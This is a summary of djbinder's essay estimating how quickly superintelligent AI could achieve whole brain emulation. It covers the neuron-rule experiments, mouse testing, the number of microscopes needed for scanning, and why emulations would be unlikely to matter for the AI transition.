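In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder estimates how long emulation would take if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow. AI could design the experiments and trace the neurons almost immediately, but tissue would still have to grow, soak in chemicals and be imaged under a microscope. These three steps would have to happen mostly in order.

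| Step | Months | What sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3–12 | each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature |
| Test the method on a mouse | 2–4 | each scan takes weeks, and mistakes mean further rounds |
| Scan the human brain and build its map | 2–4 | chemical preparation takes several weeks, and imaging depends on the number of microscopes |

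The author gives a total of about six months at the very optimistic end, but thinks more than 12 months is more realistic. The shortest times in the table add up to seven months, not six, and the longest add up to 20.

To find the rules, researchers would grow neurons of a known type, stimulate them in a chosen way, and measure their molecules. Measuring a neuron destroys it, so they can measure each one only once. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many they would need. AI might replace some of the experiments with molecular simulations, but with today's methods these cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement. Researchers would still want at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

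Researchers would start with a mouse to catch mistakes before they destroy a human brain. If they discovered after a human scan that they had failed to label an important protein, they couldn't go back and label it. Slow errors would be the hardest to find. A copy might behave normally for an hour but drift over a year because its synapses changed by slightly wrong rules. At five times human speed, simulating that year would take about ten weeks. Cautious researchers might also test a monkey, which would add months.

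Scanning a human brain depends mainly on having enough equipment. Finishing in one year would take 16,000 of the proposed fast light microscopes and up to 2,000 laboratory workers or equivalent robots. Finishing in three months would take 64,000 microscopes. The world makes a few hundred comparable instruments a year, so factories would have to build the microscopes while other researchers worked on the neurons. A machine that was brilliant at mathematics but had no factories would take much longer to complete the scan.

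A better scanner might shorten this, but the author doubts that even a superintelligence could find a fundamentally different one. Researchers can already X-ray preserved brain tissue at a resolution finer than 40 nanometres without slicing it, but so far they have done this only with tiny samples. At the present speed, scanning a human brain would take millions of years. Scanning a living brain would require getting petabytes of data out without damaging the brain. These are good reasons for doubt, but it is hard to trust predictions about what a superintelligence can't do.

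By the time a brain emulation ran, it would have little chance of starting an intelligence explosion. By the author's estimate, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. People might still want emulations to study the brain or to preserve someone's mind, but they would be unlikely to choose them as a cheaper way to do research.

A worldwide ban on further AI development could change that, because people might then want copies of trusted human minds to run or improve. The author multiplies two guesses of 10 per cent to get about a 1 per cent chance that such a ban holds and emulations are useful. Even then, emulation would probably depend on AI built before the ban, since working out the rules that neurons follow seems to require something close to human-level AI.

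Brain research done before human-level AI would then save little time. The author estimates that if such AI were ten years away, everything the emulation field learned in the meantime would shorten the later project by about two months. The AI would redo most of the intellectual work, and an existing map of a mouse brain would help only if it included the right molecules.
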